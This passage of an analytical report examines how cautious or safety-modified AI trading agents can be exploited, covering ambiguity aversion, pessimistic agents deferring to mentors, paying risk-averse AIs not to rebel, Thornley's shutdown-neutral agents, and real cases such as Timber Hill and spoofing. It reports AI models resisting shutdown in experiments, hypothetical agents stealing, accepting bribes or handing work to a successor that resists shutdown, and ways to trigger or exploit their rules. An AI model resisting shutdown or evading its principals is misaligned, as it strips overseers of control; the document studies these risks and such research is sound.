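News can also make the agent abandon a plan that it paid to adopt. Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red or yellow, and another pays $100 if it is black or yellow. A worst-case agent values them as follows:

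| Ticket | Value before any news | Value if the ball isn't yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $0 |

The black-or-yellow ticket looks better at first because 60 balls are certain to win. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, that ticket wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls.

An exploiter can charge the agent $30 to swap the red-or-yellow ticket for the other one, and then announce whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both tickets pay $100, and the agent has spent $30 for nothing. If it isn't, the agent pays another $30 to swap back, for a total loss of $60.

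An agent that foresees the second swap will refuse the first, but foresight also gives it a reason to avoid information. Suppose it holds the black-or-yellow ticket and may exchange it for free at any time. If it learns nothing about the ball, it will keep the ticket, which it values at $66.67. If it is going to learn whether the ball is yellow, it expects to swap tickets if the ball isn't yellow, and it values that plan at only $33.33. An exploiter could therefore charge it up to $33.33 to withhold the news.

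Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that consequences like these make such preferences irrational. They added that an agent can avoid both reversing its plans and needing foresight if it lets its old plans determine how it interprets news, but that irrelevant sunk costs would then affect its choices. In their view, people who avoid unknown odds in experiments are misapplying a habit that is sensible when somebody may be manipulating the odds. This criticism applies less to a trading agent, because its counterparties do choose which bets to offer.

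Siniscalchi (2009) replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that an agent may reasonably give up information to stop its later self from overturning a good plan. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argued in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that adopting a precise probability without evidence for it isn't necessarily more rational than admitting ignorance. Even if these replies are right and the agent is rational, its principal still loses the same money to an exploiter who controls what the agent learns.

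*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives a condition under which worst-case plans stay consistent. The agent's set of probabilities must include every combination of a possible probability for the news and a possible belief after hearing it. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of yellow is between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red if the ball isn't yellow is between 1/3 and 1. Including every combination widens the chance of red from exactly 1/3 to anything between 1/9 and 1. The agent then values the black-or-yellow ticket at zero from the start, so it never makes the first swap.

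But the agent has also discarded the one thing it knew about the urn, that the chance of drawing red is one in three. It should be willing to trade a $100 claim on red at around $33.33, but it now buys only below $11.11 and never sells short. The designer must also know what news will arrive and in what order, because different news requires a different set of probabilities.

### Agents that update too much or too little

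Designers might also make an agent update slowly, so that one misleading report can't change its behaviour much. According to *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024), whether an exploiter can profit from this depends on who sees the report. In the paper's model, the agent and the exploiter start with the same belief, and the agent then receives private news. The exploiter knows how the agent updates but not what it learned. The exploiter offers a menu of bets, and the agent takes one or none.

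Suppose both think that a drug has a 50% chance of approval, and the agent gets a report that is right 70% of the time. A $100 claim on approval is then worth $70 after a good report and $30 after a bad one. Compare two agents that misjudge it:

| Agent | Value after a good report | Value after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | $70 | $30 |
| Overreacts | $80 | $20 |
| Underreacts | $60 | $40 |

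If the exploiter offers the claim at $75, the overreacting agent buys it after a good report and loses $5 on average. The exploiter doesn't need to see the report, because only an agent that has misjudged it would accept. The exploiter can make the expected loss as large as it likes by multiplying the stakes.

The same method fails against an agent that underreacts. If the exploiter offers the claim at $35, the agent wrongly buys after a bad report and loses $5 on average, but it also buys after a good report and gains $35. At any price where the agent makes a bad purchase after a bad report, it also makes a better one after a good report, so it can't lose on average across the two. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer proved that this holds for any number of possible reports and any menu of bets, provided the agent underreacts to every report.

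A slow agent is therefore safe only against someone who doesn't know the news. After a bad public report, the exploiter can carry out two-sided arbitrage by buying the claim from ordinary participants at $30 and selling it to the slow agent at $39, until the agent catches up.

A pessimistic starting belief also removes the protection. Suppose the agent updates correctly but starts at 30% instead of 50%. After a bad report it puts approval at 15.5%, so it will sell a claim worth $30 for $20. After a good report it puts approval at 50% and refuses to sell at that price. The agent therefore accepts the exploiter's $20 offer only when selling is a mistake. An agent that sometimes misreads one report as another is also vulnerable, even if it updates correctly on what it thinks it read.

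### Pessimistic agents and their mentors

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a theoretical agent that applies worst-case choice to whole models of the world. The agent keeps its most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It then scores each plan by its average reward in whichever of those models is worst for that plan, and follows the plan with the highest score.

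An agent that assumes the worst would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its action. To decide when to defer, it randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, with probabilities that match its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers if the mentor's estimated value exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

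The main safety theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the one to cause an event for the first time, with a probability that designers can raise as close to 100% as they like. This holds even if nobody thought to prohibit the event. Suppose the agent has never sold an option without collateral. One possible model fits all the evidence so far but predicts that the agent will earn nothing ever again after such a sale. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps that model in its set, so the sale has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or defers.

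Cohen and Hutter didn't consider hostile counterparties, but their rule for deferring to a mentor suggests ways to profit. If an unfamiliar proposal forces an hour's review while the agent's existing quotes stay open, an exploiter can send one just before an announcement. If the agent is offering to sell 1,000 shares at $100 when the price jumps to $103, the exploiter makes $3,000 by buying them. A counterparty might also prefer to deal with the mentor, who may be tired or know less about the contract than the agent.

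The third is to create a precedent. The theorem no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it, so a counterparty could ask the mentor to approve a small contract with an unusual clause and later offer the agent a larger contract with the same clause. Losing $1 million through that clause would still be unprecedented, so the theorem can still cover that loss, but only if the agent is pessimistic enough to guard against this narrower event as well.

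The agent's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero over time in any environment that its models include, so a counterparty there could not keep triggering reviews forever. Such an environment can include a counterparty that follows a computer program. In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. These guarantees don't limit the number of reviews or the losses before then. They also apply to an idealised agent that is generally too demanding to compute, so a practical approximation may lack them.

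### Risk-averse AIs

A cautious agent can also use one precise probability for each event but prefer safe payments to risky ones. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs in this way so that people could pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Its suggested utility function, known as constant absolute risk aversion, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. In the main example α is 0.01. Suppose the AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, and a promise of payment for cooperating a 51% chance of being honoured. It will cooperate for about $394, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI might demand more than half the universe.

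The same preference makes the AI sell gambles cheaply. For a half-chance of $200, the sure amount with the same utility is

−100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−2) + 0.5) = $56.62

The gamble is worth $100 on average, so a buyer who pays a few cents more than $56.62 for it gains about $43.38 on average. The AI prefers the cash to the gamble and will pay no more than $56.62 to buy the gamble back, however rich it has become, so the trade isn't a money pump. If the AI starts without the gamble, it will sell one short only above $143.38, so it also has a no-trade range, from $56.62 to $143.38.

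Competition among buyers shrinks their gain. Someone who holds many unrelated gambles takes on little extra risk by buying one more, so several such buyers would bid the price up towards $100. The AI can also reduce its loss by selling risk in small pieces. It values a 50% chance of $2 at 99.5 cents, so it would accept about $99.50 for a hundred independent gambles of that kind.

The discount becomes extreme for large gambles. With α at 0.01, a 50% chance of any prize is worth at most $69.31 to the AI. If it applied this utility function to its principal's money, a private buyer could pay $70 for a 50% chance of $1 million, which is worth $500,000 on average.

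Forethought therefore separates the AI's own resources from its principal's. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take worthwhile risks with the fund's money, and a principal could do the same with an AI. If the AI earns one cent for every $1,000 of profit, a 50% chance of $1 million for the principal gives the AI a 50% chance of $10, which it values at about $4.88. The AI would then refuse to sell the principal's gamble for less than about $487,500.

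An AI that works for such small sums may be easy to bribe. Forethought replies that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks its principal is 51% likely to pay $394 and an outsider is at most 50% likely to pay anything, it will stay with its principal even if the outsider offers the whole universe. But an outsider can remove most of that doubt by paying in advance. An AI that trusts its principal only 51% values any promise from the principal at no more than $71.33, so it would prefer $72 in hand. At 99% trust, the limit rises to about $460. The AI would also have to consider that the bribe might be a test and that it could lose its future wages.

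A smaller α makes the AI harder to exploit but more expensive to pay. At α = 0.000001, it values a 50% chance of $200 at only half a cent less than $100, but paying it enough not to rebel would take about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. If α is too large, the AI is so cautious that it would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than work for a 51% chance of $394.

Forethought argues that risk aversion need not make an AI less useful. Diminishing utility describes how an AI chooses between gambles, and doesn't imply that it will work less hard as it gets richer. Paying a misaligned AI might even get better work out of it. If a task would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, the risk-averse AI in Forethought's example would do it for $1.99, while a risk-neutral one would require almost 2% of the universe.

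Forethought also argues that the AI would have no reason to abandon its preferences. They satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which rule out the usual money pumps and, combined with coherent probabilities, the usual Dutch books. If the AI rejects each of a set of independent gambles, it also rejects the whole set, whereas some risk-averse agents change their minds when they consider many gambles together.

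This consistency costs money for anyone whose funds the AI manages under the same preferences. A thousand independent gambles, each with a 50% chance of paying $200, are worth $100,000 on average and will almost certainly pay more than $85,000 in total. The AI would still sell them all for about $56,620. A person might notice that the collection is nearly safe, but the AI's preferences give it no reason to treat the collection differently from each gamble alone.

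### Risk aversion in trained models

Actual models only approximate this utility function, and Forethought concedes that approximations may be open to money pumps. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and testing it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. Before this training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time. The most effective training methods raised this to about 70%, which the researchers considered too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.

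The way a question is put can also affect how much risk an agent takes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares four models trained to match a written description of a risk-averse character with models trained on sample choices. When the models could choose how much to invest instead of picking from the usual menu, those trained on sample choices often put their whole budget into the gamble. One character-trained model was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion. If a trading agent valued the same gamble differently in different formats, an exploiter could turn it into a money pump by buying the gamble in one format and selling it back in another.

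As a side effect, character training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards on a questionnaire, so an agent trained for caution might also take the same bad loans as a myopic agent. The two Gemma models applied their new caution less strongly to money for another user than to money for themselves. This is encouraging because principals want the AI to be cautious about its own wealth but not about theirs.

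*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models, found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically increased risk aversion. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompts did not remove the effect. An agent may therefore sell uncertain assets too cheaply even if nobody intended it to be risk-averse.

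## Agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences

A worst-case agent that sells only when every probability in its range favours the sale has no preference between selling and keeping when those probabilities disagree. This gap in its preferences is a side effect of its caution. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes deliberately creating a much larger gap, so that an agent has no preference about when its operators shut it down.

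### Why indifference is not enough

Suppose an agent earns money for its principal, and its operators may shut it down in March or in June. If the agent prefers June, it has a reason to block a shutdown in March. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an earlier theorem by Thornley that makes this precise. Under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better without a press, and will cause a press if it expects to do better after one.

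Making the agent indifferent between March with $100 in the bank and June with $100 is not enough, because if the June outcome improves by a dollar, the agent prefers June and again has a reason to interfere. A preferential gap persists through such changes. Thornley's example is a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. When the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, the person still chooses at random, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Preferences with gaps like this are called incomplete.

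Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. Such an agent reliably picks the better of two lives that end in March, but picks at random between one that ends in March and one that ends in June. No improvement to the June life, not even an extra million dollars, would make the agent prefer it. Developers train this behaviour by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The method has worked on simple agents.

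### From the gap to Neutrality+

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. Thornley replies that real actions only change the odds of each shutdown date, and that a competent agent will think every date at least slightly possible whatever it does. He then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change the odds among them. If you win a free ice cream, a wheel decides the flavour, and you have no favourite, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Applied to shutdown dates, this assumption gives Neutrality, the principle that the agent never gives anything up to make one date more likely than another.

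Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% |

Resisting shutdown produces 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it produces 1.2, so an ordinary agent resists. A neutral agent compares the actions date by date and allows shutdown, because allowing it is better for both dates.

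Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+, which covers these cases. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

u₁(X) + u₂(X) + … > u₁(Y) + u₂(Y) + …

where u₁(X) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at the first possible date, and so on. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that date, but this agent leaves the probabilities out. It can still invest. If it can earn $1 now or $3 later, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits for the $3.

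Designers can also give some shutdown dates more weight by rescaling the utilities for those dates. The agent then behaves like an ordinary maximiser that has fixed odds for its shutdown date and is certain it can't change them.

### Swapping A for B and B for A-minus

Incomplete preferences expose the agent to a different kind of money pump from the one used on Gustafsson's professor. Let A be a shutdown in March with $100 in the principal's account, A-minus the same shutdown with $99, and B a shutdown in June with $100. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. An exploiter offers to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. If the agent accepts each offer with a probability of one half, a full round takes four offers on average, so 1,000 offers would cost the principal about $250. Because no difference in money gives the agent a preference between shutdowns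 in different months, the exploiter could also make A-minus a shutdown with only $1 and take $99 in a single round.

Under Thornley's remedy, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent has turned down A, so it refuses A-minus, which is worse than A. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A-minus.

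For each shutdown date, the agent must remember the best option it gave up, but no others. If it starts every session with an empty record, an exploiter can offer the first swap in one session and the second in another. Two copies of the agent that don't share a record have the same weakness.

The rule abandons decision-tree separability, the axiom that a choice should depend only on what is still available. An agent that gave up A for B will refuse A-minus, but an agent that started with B might accept it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would object, as they did to some worst-case agents, that the agent is letting sunk costs affect its choice. For a principal, this drawback is minor compared with the benefit of blocking the pump.

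### Does the gap survive the rule?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved more general results about such rules. A pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every trade, as the professor's did. The pump with A and B is non-forcing, because the agent may refuse either swap. Petersen showed that an agent whose preferences contain no cycles is safe from forcing pumps even without foresight, if it knows what each choice will bring. To block non-forcing pumps as well, he proposed Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable now, unless another currently acceptable plan was better than it at an earlier point. An agent that follows the rule and reasons backwards from future choices avoids sure losses even when outcomes are uncertain.

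A rule that keeps excluding options might gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, until the agent behaves as if it ranked everything. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it can't happen if the agent knows what choices may lie ahead. Some trammelling can occur when unforeseen choices bring new options, but Petersen proved that it is limited. When options fall into classes, with rankings inside each class and none between classes, at least one option from each class always stays unranked against the others. For a POST agent each shutdown date is a class, so the best outcome for March would stay unranked against the best outcome for June.

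John Wentworth, who had argued earlier that incomplete preferences lead to bad choices, objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete. If the plan keeps the shutdown button unpressed, the agent might stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen answered that the rule shows only which plans the agent is willing to choose between, and that Thornley's other conditions keep the agent from interfering with the button. But Petersen had not yet worked out how the rule and those conditions would combine.

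Wentworth also pictured the agent as two smaller agents, one caring only about cases where somebody presses the button and the other only about cases where nobody does. He suggested that the two would trade, arranging a press in the cases where the first gains most and preventing a press where the second gains most. Thornley accepts in his paper that Neutrality+ can lead to very similar behaviour.

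### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Behind this dispute is a broader argument, which Omohundro and Yudkowsky developed, that gaps of any kind won't last in capable agents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: it ranks any two options or is indifferent between them.
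- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: its preference between A and B doesn't change when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is better than B and another is worse.

According to the argument, anyone can exploit an agent that violates one of these axioms, and a capable agent will avoid exploitation, so capable agents will maximise expected utility.

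Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. Dutch book theorems are, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem rules out strategies that are worse than another in every respect, but it assumes complete preferences from the start. The case for exploitability therefore has to rely on money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent behaves, such as that it ignores the options it has given up.

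Gustafsson gives the most thorough reply, with a money-pump argument for every axiom, each aimed at an agent that knows in advance what it will face. But *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) points out that the argument for continuity doesn't involve a sure loss. It shows only that an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% or a 0.01% risk. An agent with an absolute prohibition behaves this way. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness correctly predicts how advanced AI will behave.

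Bales doubts that AI would avoid every money pump, even if violating any axiom of expected utility theory exposed an agent to one. Company boards that vote by majority can have circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. An exploiter could often make money more easily through fraud, threats or better information, which work against expected-utility maximisers too. Removing every vulnerability to money pumps also takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities. Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that development will push AI towards expected-utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

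Trading is a clear example of this risk. If developers train a trading agent on its own profits while exploiters are taking money through a gap in its preferences, the training may close the gap and remove the safety property with it.

Capable agents may still follow the memory rule even if the broader argument is right that they maximise expected utility. Bales notes that any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. An agent that refuses A-minus because it once gave up A, for example, maximises a function that covers its whole history, including the options it refused. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI must violate some of the axioms. Non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity because they let some outcomes outweigh any amount of others.

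### The price of a bet on the shutdown date

If Thornley is right that real actions leave every shutdown date possible, the money pump with A and B will rarely arise, because Neutrality+ ranks all such actions. An exploiter would do better to look at the agent's prices.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if shutdown comes at date k, and costs c whatever happens. Let wᵢ be the utility of an extra dollar if shutdown comes at date i. Buying the contract adds wₖ to the agent's total and subtracts c times the sum of all the weights. It therefore buys whenever c is below

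wₖ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The probability of shutdown at date k doesn't appear in the formula. With three possible dates and equal weights, the agent values a $100 contract on any of them at $33.33:

| Shutdown date | True probability | Fair price | Agent's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first year | 80% | $80 | $33.33 |
| End of second year | 15% | $15 | $33.33 |
| End of third year | 5% | $5 | $33.33 |

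An exploiter can buy the first contract from the agent for $34 and sell it to ordinary participants for $80. It can also buy the third from them for $5 and sell it to the agent for $33. The two trades earn $74 without risk, even if the agent knows the true probabilities. The agent's three prices add up to $100, so nobody can make a Dutch book from these contracts alone.

The agent also misprices contracts that don't mention shutdown if their payouts are correlated with it. In the earlier crash example, the chance of a crash is 47% if the operators press the button and 2.4% if they don't. If the agent weights the two cases equally, it will pay up to $24.73 for cover worth $10, whereas an agent with utility indifference would sell the same cover for $2.41.

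Thornley doesn't discuss such contracts, but his method of scaling utilities partly fixes the problem. If designers set the weights at 80, 15 and 5, all three prices are correct. They stay correct if the first year passes without a shutdown, because the remaining weights then give probabilities of 75% and 25%. However, training fixes the weights, while the true probabilities change as events unfold. If a regulator's investigation raises the chance of a first-year shutdown to 95%, the agent will still sell that contract for $81.

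Letting the weights follow the agent's own forecasts would correct the price but remove the safety property. The agent would again take into account its influence on the shutdown date, which would give it a reason to resist shutdown. The weights could safely follow an outside forecast only if the agent's actions couldn't affect that forecast.

The same indifference to the odds gives the neutral agent an advantage over Holtman's design, in which a large enough bet could give the agent a reason to interfere with its button. A neutral agent that stands to win $1 million from a late shutdown won't pay even a dollar to delay it. But the exploiter can influence the shutdown date. After buying the first-year contract, it could report the agent to a regulator and collect $100 when the operators respond by shutting the agent down.

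### Work that leads to shutdown

Thornley does respond to a related problem, which he calls recklessness. For example, an agent can earn $1 by honest work or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running in the next period. The risk of shutdown before then is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. The principal would make $100 on average from work and $3 from theft, but a neutral agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whether or not shutdown follows. A competitor could remove the agent from a market by offering it slightly more than its usual rate for a job that will get it switched off.

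He replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to avoid illegal acts. Retraining can remove each bad habit once people have seen it, but the principal still bears the harm from its first occurrence.

Thorstad argues more generally that designs like these reduce performance too much, given the weak evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown when it matters. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while solving maths problems. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

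A neutral agent may also arrange to shut down after bad news, which Thornley calls managing the news. This exposes it to the lottery trick from utility indifference, in which a ticket comes with a device that shuts the agent down unless the ticket wins. A neutral agent that gives equal weight to running and shutting down will pay up to $500,000 for the 10-cent ticket that the utility-indifferent agent valued at $1 million.

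Thornley argues that such commitments usually take a lot of resources, and that the agent will make them in the way that takes the fewest, which is probably also the most visible. He calls a commitment to shut down after anything but the best news "fairly benign". That may be true for safety, but the principal has still paid for the ticket.

### A pump whose cure is resisting shutdown

Managing the news also makes the agent violate independence, which creates another money pump. Thornley gives an example in which a coin toss may present the agent with this choice:

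| Option | Earnings if shutdown is early | Earnings if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1 | $6 | 20% |
| Y | $1 | $5 | 80% |

If the coin lands the other way, the agent gets a poor job that pays $1 and always ends late. We can think of Y as paying a dollar to resist shutdown. Once the agent faces the choice, it prefers X to Y and, with equal weights, would pay up to 50 cents to get X instead.

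Before the toss, the agent prefers to commit to Y because its average earnings after a late shutdown include those from the poor job, and Y makes the good outcome a larger share of late shutdowns. The average is $2.78 with Y and $1.83 with X, so the agent would pay up to 47 cents to change its plan from X to Y. If an exploiter charges 40 cents for that change and another 40 cents to change back after the toss, the agent loses 40 cents when it gets the poor job and 80 cents when it doesn't.

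An agent that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first, although Gustafsson has constructed other money pumps for agents with foresight. The agent could also keep to its original plan whatever happened, a policy known as resolute choice. But its original plan here is Y, so sticking to it would mean resisting shutdown.

Thornley recognises a similar danger that such pumps might lead the agent to change its own preferences until it favoured Y. He expects this to be difficult and resource-intensive, and to probably happen openly enough for people to notice and shut the agent down.

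The agent might instead give its trading to a new program that simply maximises profit. That program would price shutdown contracts correctly, but it would have an ordinary agent's reasons to resist shutdown. Thornley concedes that POST alone does not rule this out. He points out that an agent can copy itself much more easily than it can build a capable successor without its neutrality. Any copies would be neutral too, but they would also quote the same wrong prices.

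## Trading programs whose rules were discovered

Most of the losses described so far follow from how designers define an agent, and few come from records of real trades. Programs that trade by a fixed rule provide more direct evidence, although most of them had nothing to do with safety. The brokerage Timber Hill wanted its pricing program to earn the gap between its buying and selling prices, and blockchain developers chose fixed pricing formulas because they need little computing. (The portfolio insurers of 1987, whose rule protected a floor, are a closer match.)

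These programs resemble a safety-modified agent because they kept following a rule that others could learn, even while it was losing them money. They can therefore show how outsiders discover such a rule and how much money they can take, but not what a particular safety modification would cost, since that depends on how far it moves the agent's prices from everyone else's. A more capable agent might also notice its losses and stop trading.

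### Timber Hill's pricing program

Timber Hill's program quoted prices for shares on the Oslo stock exchange, usually keeping both a buy order and a sell order open all day. In late 2007 and early 2008, two day traders who didn't know each other found the same weakness in it. In some rarely traded shares, the program moved both its prices after every trade, however small. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

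The judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett (2012), describes how the traders used the weakness. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and every trade moves both prices by 1 krone. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100, then ten more at 101, ten at 102 and ten at 103. The program now buys at 103, so the trader sells it 515 shares at that price and, after the program lowers its price, the other 515 at 102. The shares cost 103,060 kroner and sell for 105,575, a profit of 2,515 kroner. The three small purchases cost little but raise the price the program will pay for the whole holding. The traders also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

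Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30, over about four months. The traders made 243,000 and 156,442 kroner before brokerage fees, or about 5,500 kroner per instance, though they sometimes lost money. They had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else traded, and the method worked largely because few other people traded these shares.

The traders identified the program from the confirmation of their first trade, which showed that they were dealing with Timber Hill. They could infer its rule by watching its prices, so they did not need its code. The exchange's monitoring system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

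### Three judges against two

In October 2010 an Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, but in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation. The majority acquitted the men, with some doubt, because they had traded openly and on a small scale, and had done little harm to the wider market. Expert witnesses had also testified that market professionals generally accepted such trading. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, the country's trading community had come to see the pair as "Robin Hood figures".

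Justice Webster, writing for the majority, added that a firm may sensibly treat the risk of exploitation as a cost of automation, because a better program might cost more than the losses it prevents. Justice Tønder, dissenting, replied that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas a programming error continues until someone responsible for the program discovers it. He thought the two men should have reported the weakness to the regulator.

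The ruling suggests that a principal can't rely on the courts to punish people who trade openly against its agent's rule, although a larger and more damaging scheme might have led to a different result. Webster's argument about costs also applies to safety modifications, since a principal may accept a known loss in return for a safer agent. But Timber Hill could remove the opportunity without giving up anything it valued, by no longer moving its prices after every trade. Designers of a safety modification may have no such repair if the exploitable rule is also what makes the agent safe.

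### False orders that mislead other programs

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them, so that others misjudge supply or demand. The two Norwegians bought real shares and risked being left with them, whereas a spoofer tries to avoid trading on the false orders. Suppose a spoofer wants to sell 100 shares and places a large false order to buy. Programs that take buying orders as a sign of rising prices then raise their bids. The spoofer sells the shares to these programs, which pay too much for them, and cancels the false order.

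Courts have punished spoofers more severely. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under a 2010 American ban on spoofing. His programs placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, while smaller orders on the other side of the market went through. He made about $1.4 million in less than three months. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

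Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman simulated this kind of market in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017). Their traders could either ignore other people's orders or use them to predict prices. Using the orders was generally the better strategy when there was no spoofer. A spoofer could mislead the traders who used them and push prices in the direction it wanted. When Wang and Wellman let the traders adapt, fewer of them used the orders, but in most of the simulated markets some still did. The information was still valuable enough to outweigh the losses from spoofing, so the market stayed vulnerable.

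*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) found a similar pattern in a simulated market with 1,000 traders that ignored the order book and ten fast programs that read it. Spoofing harmed the ten programs, and larger false orders harmed them more, up to a limit. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites consistent evidence from real markets, where earlier research found that spoofing was profitable and more likely in busy periods.

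Detection can reduce the damage even when it fails to catch the spoofer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer adapted its orders to evade a detector. The disguised orders manipulated the market less effectively.

The main danger for a safety-modified agent is a trigger that responds to other people's orders. If a rule makes the agent sell when buy orders disappear, an exploiter might activate it by placing and cancelling buy orders, which costs almost nothing. A trigger that responds only to completed trades is more expensive to activate, though Timber Hill's experience shows that a few small trades may be enough.

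### Why blockchain pools trade at stale prices

Automated market makers on blockchains provide the best measurements of what a fixed rule costs. These programs hold a pool of two currencies and trade with anyone at a price set by a formula. Their design comes from earlier programs for prediction markets, some of which have a guaranteed maximum loss. Liquidity providers, who supply the currencies, receive the trading fees and bear the losses, so they are the principals.

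The most common formula keeps the product of the two holdings constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, so the product is 1 million and the price is $100 per token. The token's price on other exchanges then jumps to $121. The pool has no information about other exchanges, so its price stays at $100 until somebody trades with it.

An arbitrageur pays in $1,000 and takes out 9.09 tokens. The pool now holds $11,000 and 90.91 tokens, which still multiply to 1 million, and its price is $121. The arbitrageur sells the tokens elsewhere for $1,100 and keeps $100. This is two-sided arbitrage, and the arbitrageur needs to know only the current price elsewhere, not forecast future prices.

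If the price later falls back to $100, another arbitrageur can buy 9.09 tokens elsewhere for $909 and exchange them for $1,000 from the pool. The pool again holds 100 tokens and $10,000, but trading at market prices would have let it sell the tokens for $1,100 and buy them back for $909. It has missed a gain of $191, all of which went to arbitrageurs.

*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) measures the loss by comparing the pool with a portfolio that always holds the same number of tokens but trades at current market prices. This portfolio serves much the same purpose as the unmodified benchmark, because it differs from the pool only in lacking the rule that makes the pool trade at old prices.

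We can derive the average loss from the formula. Half of the pool's value is always in tokens. When the market price rises by a small fraction r, the pool sells about r/2 of its tokens, which are worth r/4 of the whole pool. It sells them at an average price about r/2 below the new market price. As a share of the pool's value, it therefore loses

r/4 × r/2 = r²/8

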